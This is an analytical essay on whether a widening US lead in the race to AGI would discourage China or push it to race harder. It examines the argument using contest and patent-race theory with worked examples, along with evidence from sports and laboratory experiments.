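# Does a Wider Lead Make AI Laggards Race Harder or Give Up?

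## The claim that a wide lead discourages rivals, and how to test it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build one, and since 2024 a number of American officials, researchers and executives have argued that democracies must build it first. Some of them want a national AGI project, a government-led or government-funded programme that pools money, chips and researchers. One argument for such a project is that if the winner's lead is wide enough, the loser will see that it cannot catch up and will stop trying. Critics expect a losing rival, China above all, to spend more, take more risks with safety, steal the leader's work or attack the leader.

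In an AI race, the frontrunner is the competitor closest to the goal, and a laggard is any competitor behind the frontrunner. The lead, or gap, is the distance between them. Analysts measure it either in capability (how much better the frontrunner's models score on tests) or in time (how many months the laggard needs to reach the frontrunner's present level).

### Who makes the claim

The best-known official call for a national AGI project does not depend on discouraging rivals. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on economic ties with China and their security implications, put the project first among the ten key recommendations of its *2024 Report to Congress*. It asked for a "Manhattan Project-like program", named after the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, with multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies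 and a "DX" rating to give their supplies national priority. The recommendation contains no forecast of China's response. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, justified the project to Reuters by saying that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power, and that China was already racing (Martina and Tong, 2024). If being first does shift the balance of power, it is worth having whether China gives up or races harder. The commission was still asking for the project in February 2025, when Axios (2025) interviewed two other commissioners.

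The idea that rivals will stop comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who set it out in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any person, with the technological edge that let a US-led coalition destroy the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war in 1991. He thinks such a lead might even make it possible to eliminate a rival's nuclear forces before they could fire. Under his proposal, the United States offers China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. Chinese leaders will know that they have lost, so "their only option is to come to the table". They get a guarantee of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits. In return, according to a companion chapter, *IV. The Project*, countries that accept must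 give up their own superintelligence projects and submit to limits on military uses of AI. Aschenbrenner calls it a "hope" that the offer would reduce the incentive to race.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a similar bargain in an October 2024 essay. Democracies would combine military superiority with an offer to share the benefits of AI, until their worst adversaries were better off if they "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits", as quoted in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*. *The AGI Entente Delusion*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, argues against this strategy because the only winners of a US-China race to AGI would be the machines. If Tegmark is right, the frontrunner will have no benefits to offer its rivals, because it will not control the AI it has built.

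Even the strongest version of the claim requires much more than a wide lead. Extra work by the laggard must barely change who wins, and the laggard must know this. The frontrunner must also offer something better than continuing to race, and the laggard must believe that the frontrunner will keep its word after winning. Without such an offer, a laggard facing total defeat gains nothing by stopping. Chinese leaders would notice a difference between the two published offers. Aschenbrenner promises not to interfere in their affairs, while Amodei's coalition asks countries to support a strategy to promote democracy, which the Chinese Communist Party could reasonably read as a plan to end its rule.

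Later statements make a weaker claim. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper published in May 2026 on two possible outcomes of the US-China competition, argues for a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic expects such a lead to reduce the pressure on companies to release models without proper testing and to improve the prospects of safety talks with China. It does not predict that China will withdraw. It also objects to the word "race", because there may be no finish line after which one side has conclusively won. If there isn't one, the side that is behind never reaches a point where it has definitely lost, which gives it less reason to give up.

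### Slowing the leader and stopping the laggard

Advocates tend to merge the claim that a frontrunner with a wide lead has time to pause for safety (the slow-down claim) with the claim that a laggard facing such a lead stops racing (the discouragement claim). Aschenbrenner makes both within a few paragraphs. He argues that the United States could "cash in" part of a two-year lead on safety work, perhaps delaying by six months at a critical point, and that China would accept a deal rather than keep racing.

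Testing the slow-down claim is mostly arithmetic, and the result depends on how wide the lead is today. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. The gap looks much smaller when measured by performance. The state newspaper's article *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3 percent in October. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 percent in June, compared with an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous twelve months. Both kinds of figure can be right, because gaining a few points on a test may take many months.

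A six-month pause would leave 18 months of a 24-month lead, but only three months of a nine-month lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, hopes that slowing down could give safety research "even an extra year or two", and believes that the United States would keep its lead if the pacing were coordinated. If only American companies slowed down by that much, and China kept its present speed, a nine-month lead would be too short. Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead is "nowhere near that long".

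tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, ask how the gap would change if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, which includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one). A laggard that relies partly on copying has less to copy when the frontrunner pauses, so it would probably close the gap more slowly than its lag in months suggests.

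None of this requires China to give up, because a frontrunner can pause while the laggard works at full speed, as long as the lead outlasts the pause. But the two claims can conflict. Discouragement depends on the laggard believing that it has no chance, and a frontrunner that pauses to work on safety gives it a better chance of catching up. A Chinese planner who was ready to cut the budget might reconsider after an American pause.

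The discouragement claim also has a timing problem, because it concerns a lead that already exists, while a national project starts before it has produced one. Aschenbrenner does not expect China to stay out of the race in the meantime, and advises planning for "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort" once its leaders grasp what is at stake. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) similarly suggests that merging Western projects would prompt China to speed up. An advocate of the discouragement claim can accept all this and still expect China to give up eventually, but only after a period of harder racing.

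### Three meanings of "racing harder"

"China will race harder" can describe three kinds of behaviour, and they need not move together.

Effort is the money, chips and talent that a competitor puts into the race. It is the easiest of the three behaviours to observe, through budgets, data-centre construction and hiring, although a government can hide some of it. It is also the only one that the discouragement claim directly covers. Economists use the term "discouragement effect" for a fall in effort when competitors are unequal, because extra effort then does less to change the result.

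Corner-cutting means giving up safety to gain speed or capability while effort stays the same. A laboratory might shorten its tests before release, or move researchers from safety to capabilities. Anthropic associates this danger with a close race, where companies on both sides hurry and governments hesitate to regulate. Aschenbrenner also fears a tight race, but he describes how a laggard could win by being less careful. In his scenario, China steals a model that can automate AI research, is less cautious than the Americans, and overtakes them.

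Hostile acts against the frontrunner range from stealing its models to sabotage and military attack. Aschenbrenner, the main advocate of the claim, acknowledges all three dangers. He wants the deal partly to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage Western projects, and he expects a strong incentive to disable a rival's computing clusters before that rival's lead becomes permanent. Unlike the critics, he is confident that a large lead, combined with an offer, would contain these dangers.

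The distinction matters for testing the claim. Suppose a government decides that its own AGI programme is hopeless, halves the budget and gives the savings to its intelligence service. An observer who counts chips would conclude that the lead had discouraged it, even though the frontrunner now faced a more dangerous opponent. The reverse can also happen, when a laggard spends more but takes its time over safety because it has accepted second place. A rise in Chinese spending after the gap widens is weak evidence by itself that the wider gap caused it, since spending might have risen anyway as AI became more profitable. The useful comparison is with what China would have spent had the gap stayed the same.

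### A race as a game

Much of the theory on this question comes from game-theoretic models. Such a model specifies the players, the choices open to each, and a number, called a payoff, for how much each player values each possible result. The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. The equilibrium is a prediction of what calculating players could settle on, and the result may be bad for all of them.

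AI race models often include enmity, a number from 0 to 1 for how bad a rival's safe victory is for the loser. At 0 the rival's safe victory is as good for a team as its own, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster that ruins everybody. If a team values its own safe victory at 1 and a shared disaster at 0, it values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus the enmity.

A small example shows the effect of enmity. Two equal competitors each choose to be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is fast, it wins nine times in ten. A fast winner causes a disaster one time in five, and a careful winner never does. These illustrative numbers give the following average payoffs.

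| Choices | Enmity 0.2 | Enmity 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both careful | 0.90 each | 0.60 each |
| One fast, one careful | fast 0.80, careful 0.68 | fast 0.74, careful 0.24 |
| Both fast | 0.72 each | 0.48 each |

When enmity is 0.2, two careful competitors stay careful, because switching to fast would lower a competitor's payoff from 0.90 to 0.80. When enmity is 0.8, the same switch would raise its payoff from 0.60 to 0.74, so both switch and end up with 0.48. Neither will go back to being careful alone, because its payoff would fall to 0.24. But low enmity doesn't guarantee safety. If both competitors are already fast when enmity is 0.2, they stay fast, because the first to slow down would drop from 0.72 to 0.68.

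These competitors start level. A gap shifts the odds of winning towards the frontrunner, and the models differ on the laggard's best response. They also simplify by treating "China" as one player. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American champions at the frontier against a changing group of dozens in China. Some of those companies could give up while others, or the state, carried on.

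### What a forecaster has to estimate

For effort alone, the laggard's calculation fits on one line. Let Δ be the amount by which a bigger programme would raise its chance of winning, *e* the enmity, and *c* the cost of the extra effort on the same scale as the payoffs. Leaving accidents aside, the bigger programme is worth having when

Δ × *e* > *c*.

People who expect a wide lead to discourage rivals assume that it makes Δ tiny. But a wide lead may also raise *e*, because a frontrunner two years ahead can do more to the loser than one two weeks ahead. If Δ falls from 10 percentage points to 5 while *e* rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the left side grows from 0.03 to 0.045, and the laggard has more reason to spend than before.

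A laggard's response to a wide lead depends on how much it could still change its odds of catching up, and the evidence on this differs by input. For computing power, Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps that projects Huawei will produce 4 percent as much in total as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Aschenbrenner points to electricity, where China added roughly as much capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and to the ease of stealing algorithms. He also recalls that Google looked far behind OpenAI in late 2022 but was competing seriously a year and a half later.

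**The consequences of losing.** The more complete the dominance that advocates of a wide lead promise Washington, the worse losing looks to Chinese leaders. The advocates' offer of shared benefits is meant to make losing less threatening, so a forecaster has to judge how far Chinese leaders would trust it. A guarantee of noninterference is hardest to believe when it comes from a state about to become strong enough to break it without penalty.

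A lead can discourage Beijing only if people there believe it exists. A reader would conclude from the October figure of 3 percent that China had nearly caught up, but might not conclude that from the nine-month estimate. A national project could make the gap harder to judge. Aschenbrenner wants the core research team to work in a secure facility under constant monitoring, with its secrets locked down. That would protect the lead from theft, but it would also hide the evidence meant to persuade China to stop, unless Washington found a way to show its strength without revealing its methods.

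A rival that gives up the race to AGI has alternatives to accepting the American deal. Anthropic warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster at home and selling cheap AI abroad. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) adds manufacturing, energy and engineering talent as strengths that talk of an AI lead leaves out, and asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China could also turn to theft or force, or reach an agreement before anyone has won. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown on both sides. China could accept that offer without first believing that it had lost.

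## How a gap changes the payoff to effort

A laggard's extra effort changes its chance of winning by an amount (Δ in the previous section) that depends on what the frontrunner does at the same time. Economists therefore model both sides' choices together as a contest, in which rivals compete for a prize by spending resources they cannot recover. In the simplest contest, a gap lowers the laggard's effort, but how much depends heavily on how the gap arose. In a race with several stages, a gap can make the laggard drop out or, under other assumptions, work harder than the frontrunner.

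### One prize, two efforts

Suppose that two sides compete for a prize worth V. Side 1 chooses an effort x, at a cost of c1 per unit, and side 2 chooses an effort y, at c2 per unit. Side 1 wins with probability x/(x+y), as in a raffle where each unit of effort buys one ticket. Its average payoff is

V·x/(x+y) − c1·x.

A little more effort raises side 1's chance of winning at a rate of y/(x+y)² per unit. Side 1 gains by adding effort until that rate, multiplied by V, has fallen to the unit cost. Side 2 reasons in the same way, so in equilibrium

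V·y/(x+y)² = c1 and V·x/(x+y)² = c2.

Dividing one equation by the other gives c1·x = c2·y. Both sides therefore spend the same amount of money, and the side with the lower cost gets more effort for it. Substituting this back gives

x = V·c2/(c1+c2)² and y = V·c1/(c1+c2)².

In an AI race, effort might be the amount of computing each side devotes to research, and the unit cost might be the price it pays per unit of computing. In the table, V is 1 and side 1 is the frontrunner.

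| Case | Frontrunner's effort | Laggard's effort | Spending by each side | Frontrunner's chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both costs are 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Laggard's cost rises to 3 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 75% |
| Frontrunner's cost falls to 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 67% |

Tripling the laggard's cost cuts its effort by three-quarters, while halving the frontrunner's cost cuts the laggard's effort by only a ninth. Part of the difference arises because tripling one side's cost opens a wider gap than halving the other's, but a large difference remains when the gaps are the same. If the laggard's cost rises to 2, the frontrunner wins two times in three, just as it does when its own cost halves, but the laggard's effort is 0.11 instead of 0.22. The laggard spends the same amount of money in both cases, but that money buys half as much effort when its own cost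 has doubled.

A national AGI project mostly speeds up the frontrunner, while export controls on chips handicap the laggard. In this model, the project would discourage China much less than the controls, even if both widened the lead equally. For a given gap, Chinese budgets would fall by the same amount under either policy, but the number of chips China has would fall much more under export controls.

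Total effort also moves in opposite directions, falling from 0.50 to 0.25 when the laggard's cost triples and rising from 0.50 to 0.67 when the frontrunner's cost halves. Economists disagree about how general the discouragement effect is. *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) concludes that it "has no robust theoretical foundation", at least in contests that happen once, because inequality can raise total effort as well as lower it. *Log-Supermodular Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2024) finds robust discouragement across a large family of contests with an element of luck. Total effort is the wrong measure for the dispute about China, though, because it can rise from 0.50 to 0.67 entirely through the frontrunner while the laggard eases off slightly.

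### Higher stakes work against the gap

Now suppose that the loser also suffers a penalty L, such as domination by the winner. If *p* is side 1's chance of winning, its payoff becomes

p·V − (1−p)·L − c1·x = p·(V+L) − L − c1·x.

The separate −L at the end is the same whatever side 1 does, so it doesn't affect its choice of effort. Otherwise the penalty acts exactly like a larger prize, and both sides' efforts grow in proportion to V+L. In the previous section's terms, the enmity *e* is the difference between winning and losing safely, and it takes the place of V. If enmity rises from 0.3 to 0.9, both sides triple their effort.

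When the frontrunner's cost halves, a penalty for losing equal to an eighth of the prize is enough to bring the laggard's effort back from 0.22 to 0.25. When the laggard's own cost has tripled, restoring its effort takes a penalty three times the prize. So an American project that made defeat slightly more frightening for Chinese leaders could leave them working as hard as before, but if they were severely handicapped, their effort would stay lower even after a large rise in the stakes.

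The same penalty makes a peace offer more attractive. With no penalty, the laggard's average payoff from competing is V·c1²/(c1+c2)², or 0.11 when the frontrunner's cost has halved, so it would give up the race for anything worth more than that. With a penalty of 1, competing is worth −0.78, so even an offer that only made defeat harmless would be much better than competing, if the laggard believed it. Without a believable offer, raising the stakes only increases effort.

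The raffle is also a rather noisy contest. Races differ in how decisive they are, meaning how surely a small advantage in performance wins. A common way to represent this is to raise both efforts to a power *d*, so that side 1 wins with probability x^d/(x^d + y^d). The raffle is the case where *d* = 1. At that value, a laggard whose costs are three times the frontrunner's spends 25 percent less than it would in an equal race. At *d* = 0.5, where luck matters more, it spends only 7 percent less.

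Above about *d* = 1.25, any steady effort costs the laggard more than its chance of winning is worth, and in equilibrium it makes no effort at least part of the time. The threshold is the value of *d* at which (d−1)·k^d = 1, where *k* is the ratio of the two sides' costs. Higher stakes (*V*) make a competing laggard work harder, but in this model they don't change the gap at which it starts to drop out, because the threshold doesn't depend on *V*.

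### When a small lead ends the race

Discouragement can be far more severe in a race with stages, because each side can watch the other and respond. In *Dynamic Contests*, Konrad (2010) describes this discouragement effect as common in races, tugs-of-war and elimination contests, and uses it to explain why rivals often spend much less in total than the prize is worth.

The extreme case comes from research on patent races, where the first firm to make a discovery takes the reward. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) describes two firms that research at the same fixed pace, one of which starts slightly earlier. A firm's chance of making the discovery in any week grows with its experience. The prize is large enough to reward one firm working alone, but if both worked until the discovery, both would lose money on average.

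Under these conditions the laggard quits at once, however small the leader's head start. If both firms kept going, the leader would be the first to gain enough experience to be willing to stay in whatever its rival did. The laggard would still expect a loss from continuing at that point, so it would leave. Both firms can foresee this from the beginning, so the laggard has no reason to pay for research that it would later abandon. It quits even though its chance of making the discovery first may be almost as good as the leader's.

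A small lead can push a rival out only if the prize is too small for both firms to profit on average from racing to the end. A government that regards AGI as a matter of national survival may well value the prize enough to keep racing when it is slightly behind.

Another of their models involves no luck. Firms advance towards a finish a fixed number of steps away. In each period a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one, and it sees its rival's moves one period late. A laggard one step behind may sprint or quit. A laggard two or more steps behind always quits, and the frontrunner then slows to one step per period. A larger prize does not bring the laggard back, because the frontrunner values it too and can respond to any sprint in time.

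A laggard can catch up only by gaining ground before the frontrunner notices, so the length of that delay matters. Fudenberg and colleagues show that halving the delay halves the largest deficit at which a laggard will still compete. Whether a laggard gives up therefore depends on what the frontrunner can see as well as on what the laggard knows. If Washington learned of a secret Chinese programme only after it had made up six months, a six-month American lead would not discourage China from competing.

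In the same model, when a race starts level, both firms begin with a burst of research because each knows that a two-step lead will decide the race. On average, this initial fight uses up all the profit that the eventual winner makes. So a lead that would later discourage the loser gives both sides a reason to race hardest before either has it. This fits the worry, raised in the previous section, that a national project would make China speed up while the lead was still forming.

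### How far ahead is far enough

Who quits depends on much more than the size of the gap in steps or months. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) models two players who take turns to pay for progress towards a finishing line. If one is far enough ahead, the other does nothing and the leader proceeds as if it were alone. In the doctoral thesis that sets out this joint work, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), Vickers calls the positions from which a player can do this its "safety zone". The zone's boundary depends on each player's distance from the finish, valuation of the prize, patience, and efficiency at turning spending into progress.

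A player that wants the prize enough can be the stronger competitor even when it is behind. Suppose two players are equally patient and their progress rises with the square root of their spending. Under Vickers's formula, a player that values the prize four times as much as its rival can start almost twice as far from the finish and still make the rival give up, because the rival knows it would be outspent whatever effort it could reasonably make. An American lead of some months would therefore not necessarily make the United States the stronger competitor if Beijing cared much more than Washington about the result.

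Vickers also analyses a race in which one player wants the prize and the other, the blocker, only wants to stop it. The blocker can deter the first player from moving even if the blocker is further from the finish, less efficient and less concerned about the result. It only needs to get close enough that it could credibly finish first if challenged. Both players then stop, so the blocker never has to finish the race. A laggard that wants AGI mainly to prevent American dominance resembles this blocker, so it might be able to deter the frontrunner. But Vickers assumes that both players know everything, that progress involves no luck, and that neither player minds waiting. None of these assumptions holds for AI developers.

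### Luck, leapfrogging and stored knowledge

A laggard has more reason to stay in the race when luck affects the outcome. Fudenberg and colleagues split the research into a preliminary invention and a final one. A firm that is behind on the first may still complete it first by luck, and that can put it so far ahead that its rival quits. In their models, a laggard stays in the race only if it has a chance of becoming the favourite, not just a chance of winning. By that standard, China's reason to keep racing depends on whether some new method or source of computing could put it in front, since staying close would leave it the underdog at every stage.

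In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) find that the frontrunner works harder than the laggard and that effort rises as the gap narrows. The thesis contains a fully solved case, a tug-of-war that a player wins by getting a set number of stages ahead. With more effort, the next stage is likely to come sooner, but the cost rises with the square of effort. The table shows each player's effort as a share of its effort when the two are level.

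| Gap in stages | Frontrunner's effort | Laggard's effort | Frontrunner's chance of completing the next stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.016 | 89% |

The laggard never quite stops, because a run of luck could bring it back, but it makes almost no effort when it is three stages behind. The frontrunner eases off as well. In a related three-stage race, a frontrunner with one stage left wins about 80 percent of the time against a laggard with two left. If the laggard has all three left, it wins about 6 percent of the time and makes roughly a tenth of the effort it would make if both had one stage left. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) reaches similar conclusions for a two-stage race and adds that both firms increase their effort if the laggard catches up. A laboratory test with the same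 title as Harris and Vickers's paper, *Racing with uncertainty*, gave their theory only limited support.

These results depend on an assumption about how research works. Within each stage, past effort leaves nothing behind: a laboratory that has worked on a problem for a year without success is no more likely to solve it tomorrow than one that started this morning. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, drops that assumption. In his model, the rate at which a firm makes the discovery is

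λ·u + γ·z^ψ,

where *u* is its current effort, *z* is the knowledge it has stored up, λ and γ measure how productive each is, and ψ determines whether extra knowledge brings growing or shrinking returns. If γ is zero, only current effort counts, as in the older models.

When stored knowledge keeps giving a firm a chance of success, a firm with a lot of it cuts its spending, and eventually the laggard works harder than the frontrunner. The laggard may still do less early in the race if the returns to knowledge are increasing. When a rival advances, a firm spends more if it has enough knowledge of its own and less if it has little.

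This result does not show that a wider gap makes a laggard race harder, because a laggard can outspend the frontrunner without having increased its own spending as the gap widened. In Doraszelski's model, a laggard with a small stock of knowledge spends less when the frontrunner's knowledge grows and its own stays the same. China, with dozens of companies building advanced models, looks more like a laggard with a large stock, which would respond by spending more. But the model treats the firms as identical apart from their knowledge, so it does not cover the case where one of them also pays much more for chips.

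### Second prizes and races without an end

In most patent-race models the loser gets nothing, but Doraszelski lets the loser earn a smaller reward by imitating the discovery. The effect of such a second prize on effort depends on what the loser has to do to collect it. If it comes automatically, it reduces the difference between winning and losing, so a laggard has less reason to work. A promise to share the benefits of AI with countries that stop competing discourages effort even more, because they can collect this second prize only by stopping.

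In the race by steps, a second prize that the laggard can collect only by finishing its own project gives it a reason to continue. Even a laggard that faces certain defeat will carry on at the cheap pace as long as that prize is worth more than the remaining steps cost, however far ahead the frontrunner is. A Chinese AGI that arrived a year after the American one would still be useful to factories, hospitals and the armed forces, unless the winner prevented its use. Only a frontrunner able and willing to prevent its use could make second place worthless, and doing so would also raise the penalty for losing.

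Anthropic's objection that the AI competition may have no finish line calls for a different kind of model. Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, studies two firms that innovate repeatedly and measures the gap as the difference in their number of innovations. A firm invests when it is sufficiently far ahead, to make its lead last, and also when it is behind, both to regain the lead and to keep its rival from getting out of reach. Competition is not generally fiercest when the firms are close. A laggard in such a race can work harder as the gap grows because it fears becoming too discouraged to continue, so catching up and discouragement can both occur in the same race, at different gaps.

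### News that a rival has succeeded

A laggard can also learn about the technology from a frontrunner's success. Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir (2019), in *Designing Dynamic Contests*, study a project with two stages, the first of which may turn out to be impossible. News that a rival has completed the first stage has an encouragement effect, because the stage must be possible, and a competition effect, because the rival is now ahead.

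The encouragement from a rival's success can be large. Suppose that two laboratories each think the first stage has a 50 percent chance of being possible and that, if it is, each would need a year on average to complete it. If both work at full effort for a year and neither succeeds, they should lower their estimate to 12 percent. If one then announces a success, the other's estimate jumps to 100 percent. Without the announcement, the second laboratory might have abandoned a project that could have worked.

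Whether the laggard stays after the news depends on the size of the prize. Bimpikis and colleagues derive an exact threshold. Let *c* be the cost of a year's full effort, λ and μ the average number of times per year that full effort would complete the first and the second stage, and *r* the discount rate. The frontrunner, with only the second stage left, continues if the final prize is at least c/μ. The laggard continues only if the prize is at least

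(c/μ) × (1 + (2μ+r)/λ).

If a year's effort costs 1, the second stage takes two years on average and the discount rate is 5 percent, the frontrunner needs a prize of at least 2 to keep racing. A laggard that needs a year on average to complete the first stage needs a prize of at least 4.1, but only about 2.5 if it can catch up in three months. So anything that makes catching up faster, such as distillation or published research, lowers the prize a laggard needs to keep going.

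When a leader demonstrates its progress, the laggard learns both that the goal is possible and that it is behind. This keeps the laggard in the race if it values the prize above the threshold and makes it leave if it values the prize less. Washington therefore might not discourage Beijing by making its lead visible, because a government that values AGI highly enough would treat the demonstration mainly as proof that the goal was worth pursuing. That encouragement shrinks as the laggard becomes confident for other reasons that AGI is possible, until it learns only that it is behind.

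A laggard that cuts its spending may not have given up. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) study a race in which research results arrive after a delay, and find that investment can fall, pause and resume. Without the delay, investment stays constant until the competitors' belief that the innovation is possible drops to a threshold, and then stops for good. A Chinese company that spent less on computing for several months might be waiting to see whether its last large experiment had worked.

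## Whether people and firms give up when they trail

In theory, a laggard facing a wider gap may cut its effort by a ninth, cut most of it, or stop entirely. This is hard to test against real behaviour because weak competitors trail more often and would perform worse even if they were level. A useful study compares how the same competitor performs against stronger and weaker opponents, or looks at cases where chance determines who falls behind.

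### Golfers against Tiger Woods

Brown (2011) is the best-known field study of a dominant rival. Tiger Woods won far more than any other golfer in the early 2000s but skipped many tournaments, so Brown could compare how the same golfers scored with and without him. She studied 269 tournaments on the PGA Tour, the main American men's circuit. When Woods played, highly ranked golfers took 0.6 more strokes in the first round and 1.4 more over the tournament. Brown concluded that they tried less hard because they had less chance of winning.

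Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017), in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, repeated Brown's analysis on tournaments from 1999 to 2006. Their closest copy of Brown's sample gave a first-round effect of 0.87 strokes, which fell to 0.68 when they added tournaments that Brown had left out. Connolly and Rendleman had criticised those omissions in a 2014 comment and had also raised a more serious statistical problem. Golfers at one tournament play on the same grass with the holes in the same places, so a hard course raises all their scores. An analysis that treats those scores as independent will overstate its precision. When Babington and colleagues allowed for this, they estimated an effect of 1.1 strokes over a whole tournament, with a 95 percent range from about one stroke better to three strokes worse. That range includes both zero and Brown's original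 figure.

They also studied three other stars, the golfer Annika Sörenstam and the skiers Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn, and found no clear effect on highly ranked rivals. Lower-ranked men were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to finish a downhill race when Maier took part, so they don't appear to have given up.

Tiger Woods may have unsettled the golfers in his group without discouraging the rest of the field. *How Dominant and Intimidating is Tiger Woods* (2008) estimates that players in his group scored 0.46 strokes per round worse than normal between 1998 and 2001, while any effect on the whole field was much smaller. A golfer's chance of beating Woods is about the same whether or not they play in his group, so the effect looks more like nerves than a calculated cut in effort. The effect itself is in doubt, since another study that Babington and colleagues cite, by Guryan, Kroft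 and Notowidigdo (2009), found no harm from playing alongside him.

Golf is a poor guide to a race between two states. The winner of a PGA tournament takes 18 percent of the prize money and the runner-up 10.8 percent, so a golfer who cannot beat Woods still has good reason to try to beat everyone else. In a race between two countries, the laggard comes second whether or not it tries. The contest model in Babington and colleagues' paper also predicts that a stronger rival always reduces the weaker side's effort when there are only two competitors, but in a larger field only if the rival is strong enough. For both reasons, discouragement should be stronger between two states than among 144 golfers. But a golfer who loses to Woods loses only prize money and can skip the next tournament, whereas China would have to live with whatever the United States did after winning, even if China had stopped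 spending on AGI.

### Basketball teams behind at half-time

A basketball team that trails by one point at half-time is usually about as good as one that leads by one point, so comparing the two is close to a random experiment on being slightly behind. Berger and Pope (2011), in *Can Losing Lead to Winning?*, made this comparison using 18,060 professional (NBA) games and 45,579 American college games. Normally, a team's chance of winning rises by 6 to 8 percentage points for every two-point improvement in its half-time margin. Berger and Pope looked for a jump in this pattern where leading turns into trailing, and found that teams slightly behind won more often than the pattern implied, by 5.8 to 8.0 percentage points in the NBA and 2.1 to 2.5 in college games. They attributed this to loss aversion, the tendency to care more about a loss than about a gain of the same size.

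Klein Teeselink, van den Assem and van Dolder (2020), in *Does Losing Lead to Winning?*, tested the finding on 185,268 matches in basketball, Australian football, American football and rugby. The table shows how much trailing slightly at half-time changed a team's chance of winning.

| Sample | Matches | Effect, in percentage points | 95 percent range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NBA, Berger and Pope's period | 17,535 | +8.3 | +1.6 to +15.0 |
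| NBA, other years | 17,001 | +0.9 | −5.6 to +7.4 |
| College basketball, Berger and Pope's period | 40,216 | +2.1 | −2.4 to +6.7 |
| College basketball, later years | 53,751 | −0.1 | −4.3 to +4.0 |
| Women's professional basketball | 4,499 | +6.0 | −8.4 to +20.4 |
| All four sports | 185,268 | +1.2 | −0.8 to +3.3 |
| All four sports, without Berger and Pope's periods | 127,517 | 0.0 | −2.5 to +2.5 |

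Only the NBA sample from the original period shows a clear effect. If the true average effect were 5.8 points, the new samples together would almost certainly have revealed it. Klein Teeselink and colleagues think the original result was most likely due to chance.

Pipke (2025) disagrees in *Sometimes Losing Leads to Winning*, which analyzes 546,628 professional games. He finds the half-time effect in American professional basketball in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and in leagues outside the United States long after Berger and Pope's study. He argues that it faded in the modern NBA as leading teams learned to counter the trailing team's extra motivation. If Pipke is right, a laggard can work harder without winning more often, because the frontrunner responds. Match results would then understate how much a deficit motivates people. The extra work would matter for a forecast of Chinese spending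 even if it never closed the gap.

Berger and Pope also measured effort directly by asking 111 people to press two keys in turn as fast as they could, in two 30-second rounds with a short break between them. Anyone who beat an earlier player's total won $3. During the break, some heard that they were one point behind, some that they were one point ahead, and some heard nothing about the score. Those who believed they were behind increased their effort significantly more than either other group. A later version added people who heard that they were far behind. According to *How losing can increase your chances of winning* (Jarrett, 2011), those just behind sped up far more than anyone else, and the most confident among them sped up the most. So a large deficit motivated people less than a small one, but this doesn't show that it made them give up.

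Trying harder in this experiment only tired people's fingers for half a minute, whereas a government that responds to an American lead has to find money, chips and electricity. The deficits in the experiment were also tiny. Chinese leaders who read that their models score 3 percent below American ones might feel like a team that is one point down, but a lead of 12 to 24 months would be very different, and Berger and Pope point out that their analysis of games cannot address large deficits.

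### Patent races in the laboratory

Experiments on patent races come closer to the decision a government faces, because effort costs money and competitors can fall well behind. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) ran 470 races between pairs drawn from 94 participants. The first player to collect 16 points won a prize of 20 units, worth five Canadian dollars. In each round, a player could buy no points, one point for 0.2 units or two points for 0.8. If both players bought points, each received an extra point, representing what competitors learn from each other's research. Some races started level, and in others one player started two or four points ahead.

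Progress involved no luck, so theory predicts, as in Fudenberg and colleagues' race by steps, that a player two or more points behind should stop buying at once. But followers kept buying, even though players who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time. Each player took part in five long races and five short ones, and the table shows the average number of points players bought per round.

| Races | Level | Leader | Follower | Follower as share of level |
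| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long races, played first | 1.63 | 1.58 | 1.10 | 68% |
| Short races, played second | 1.85 | 1.62 | 0.95 | 51% |
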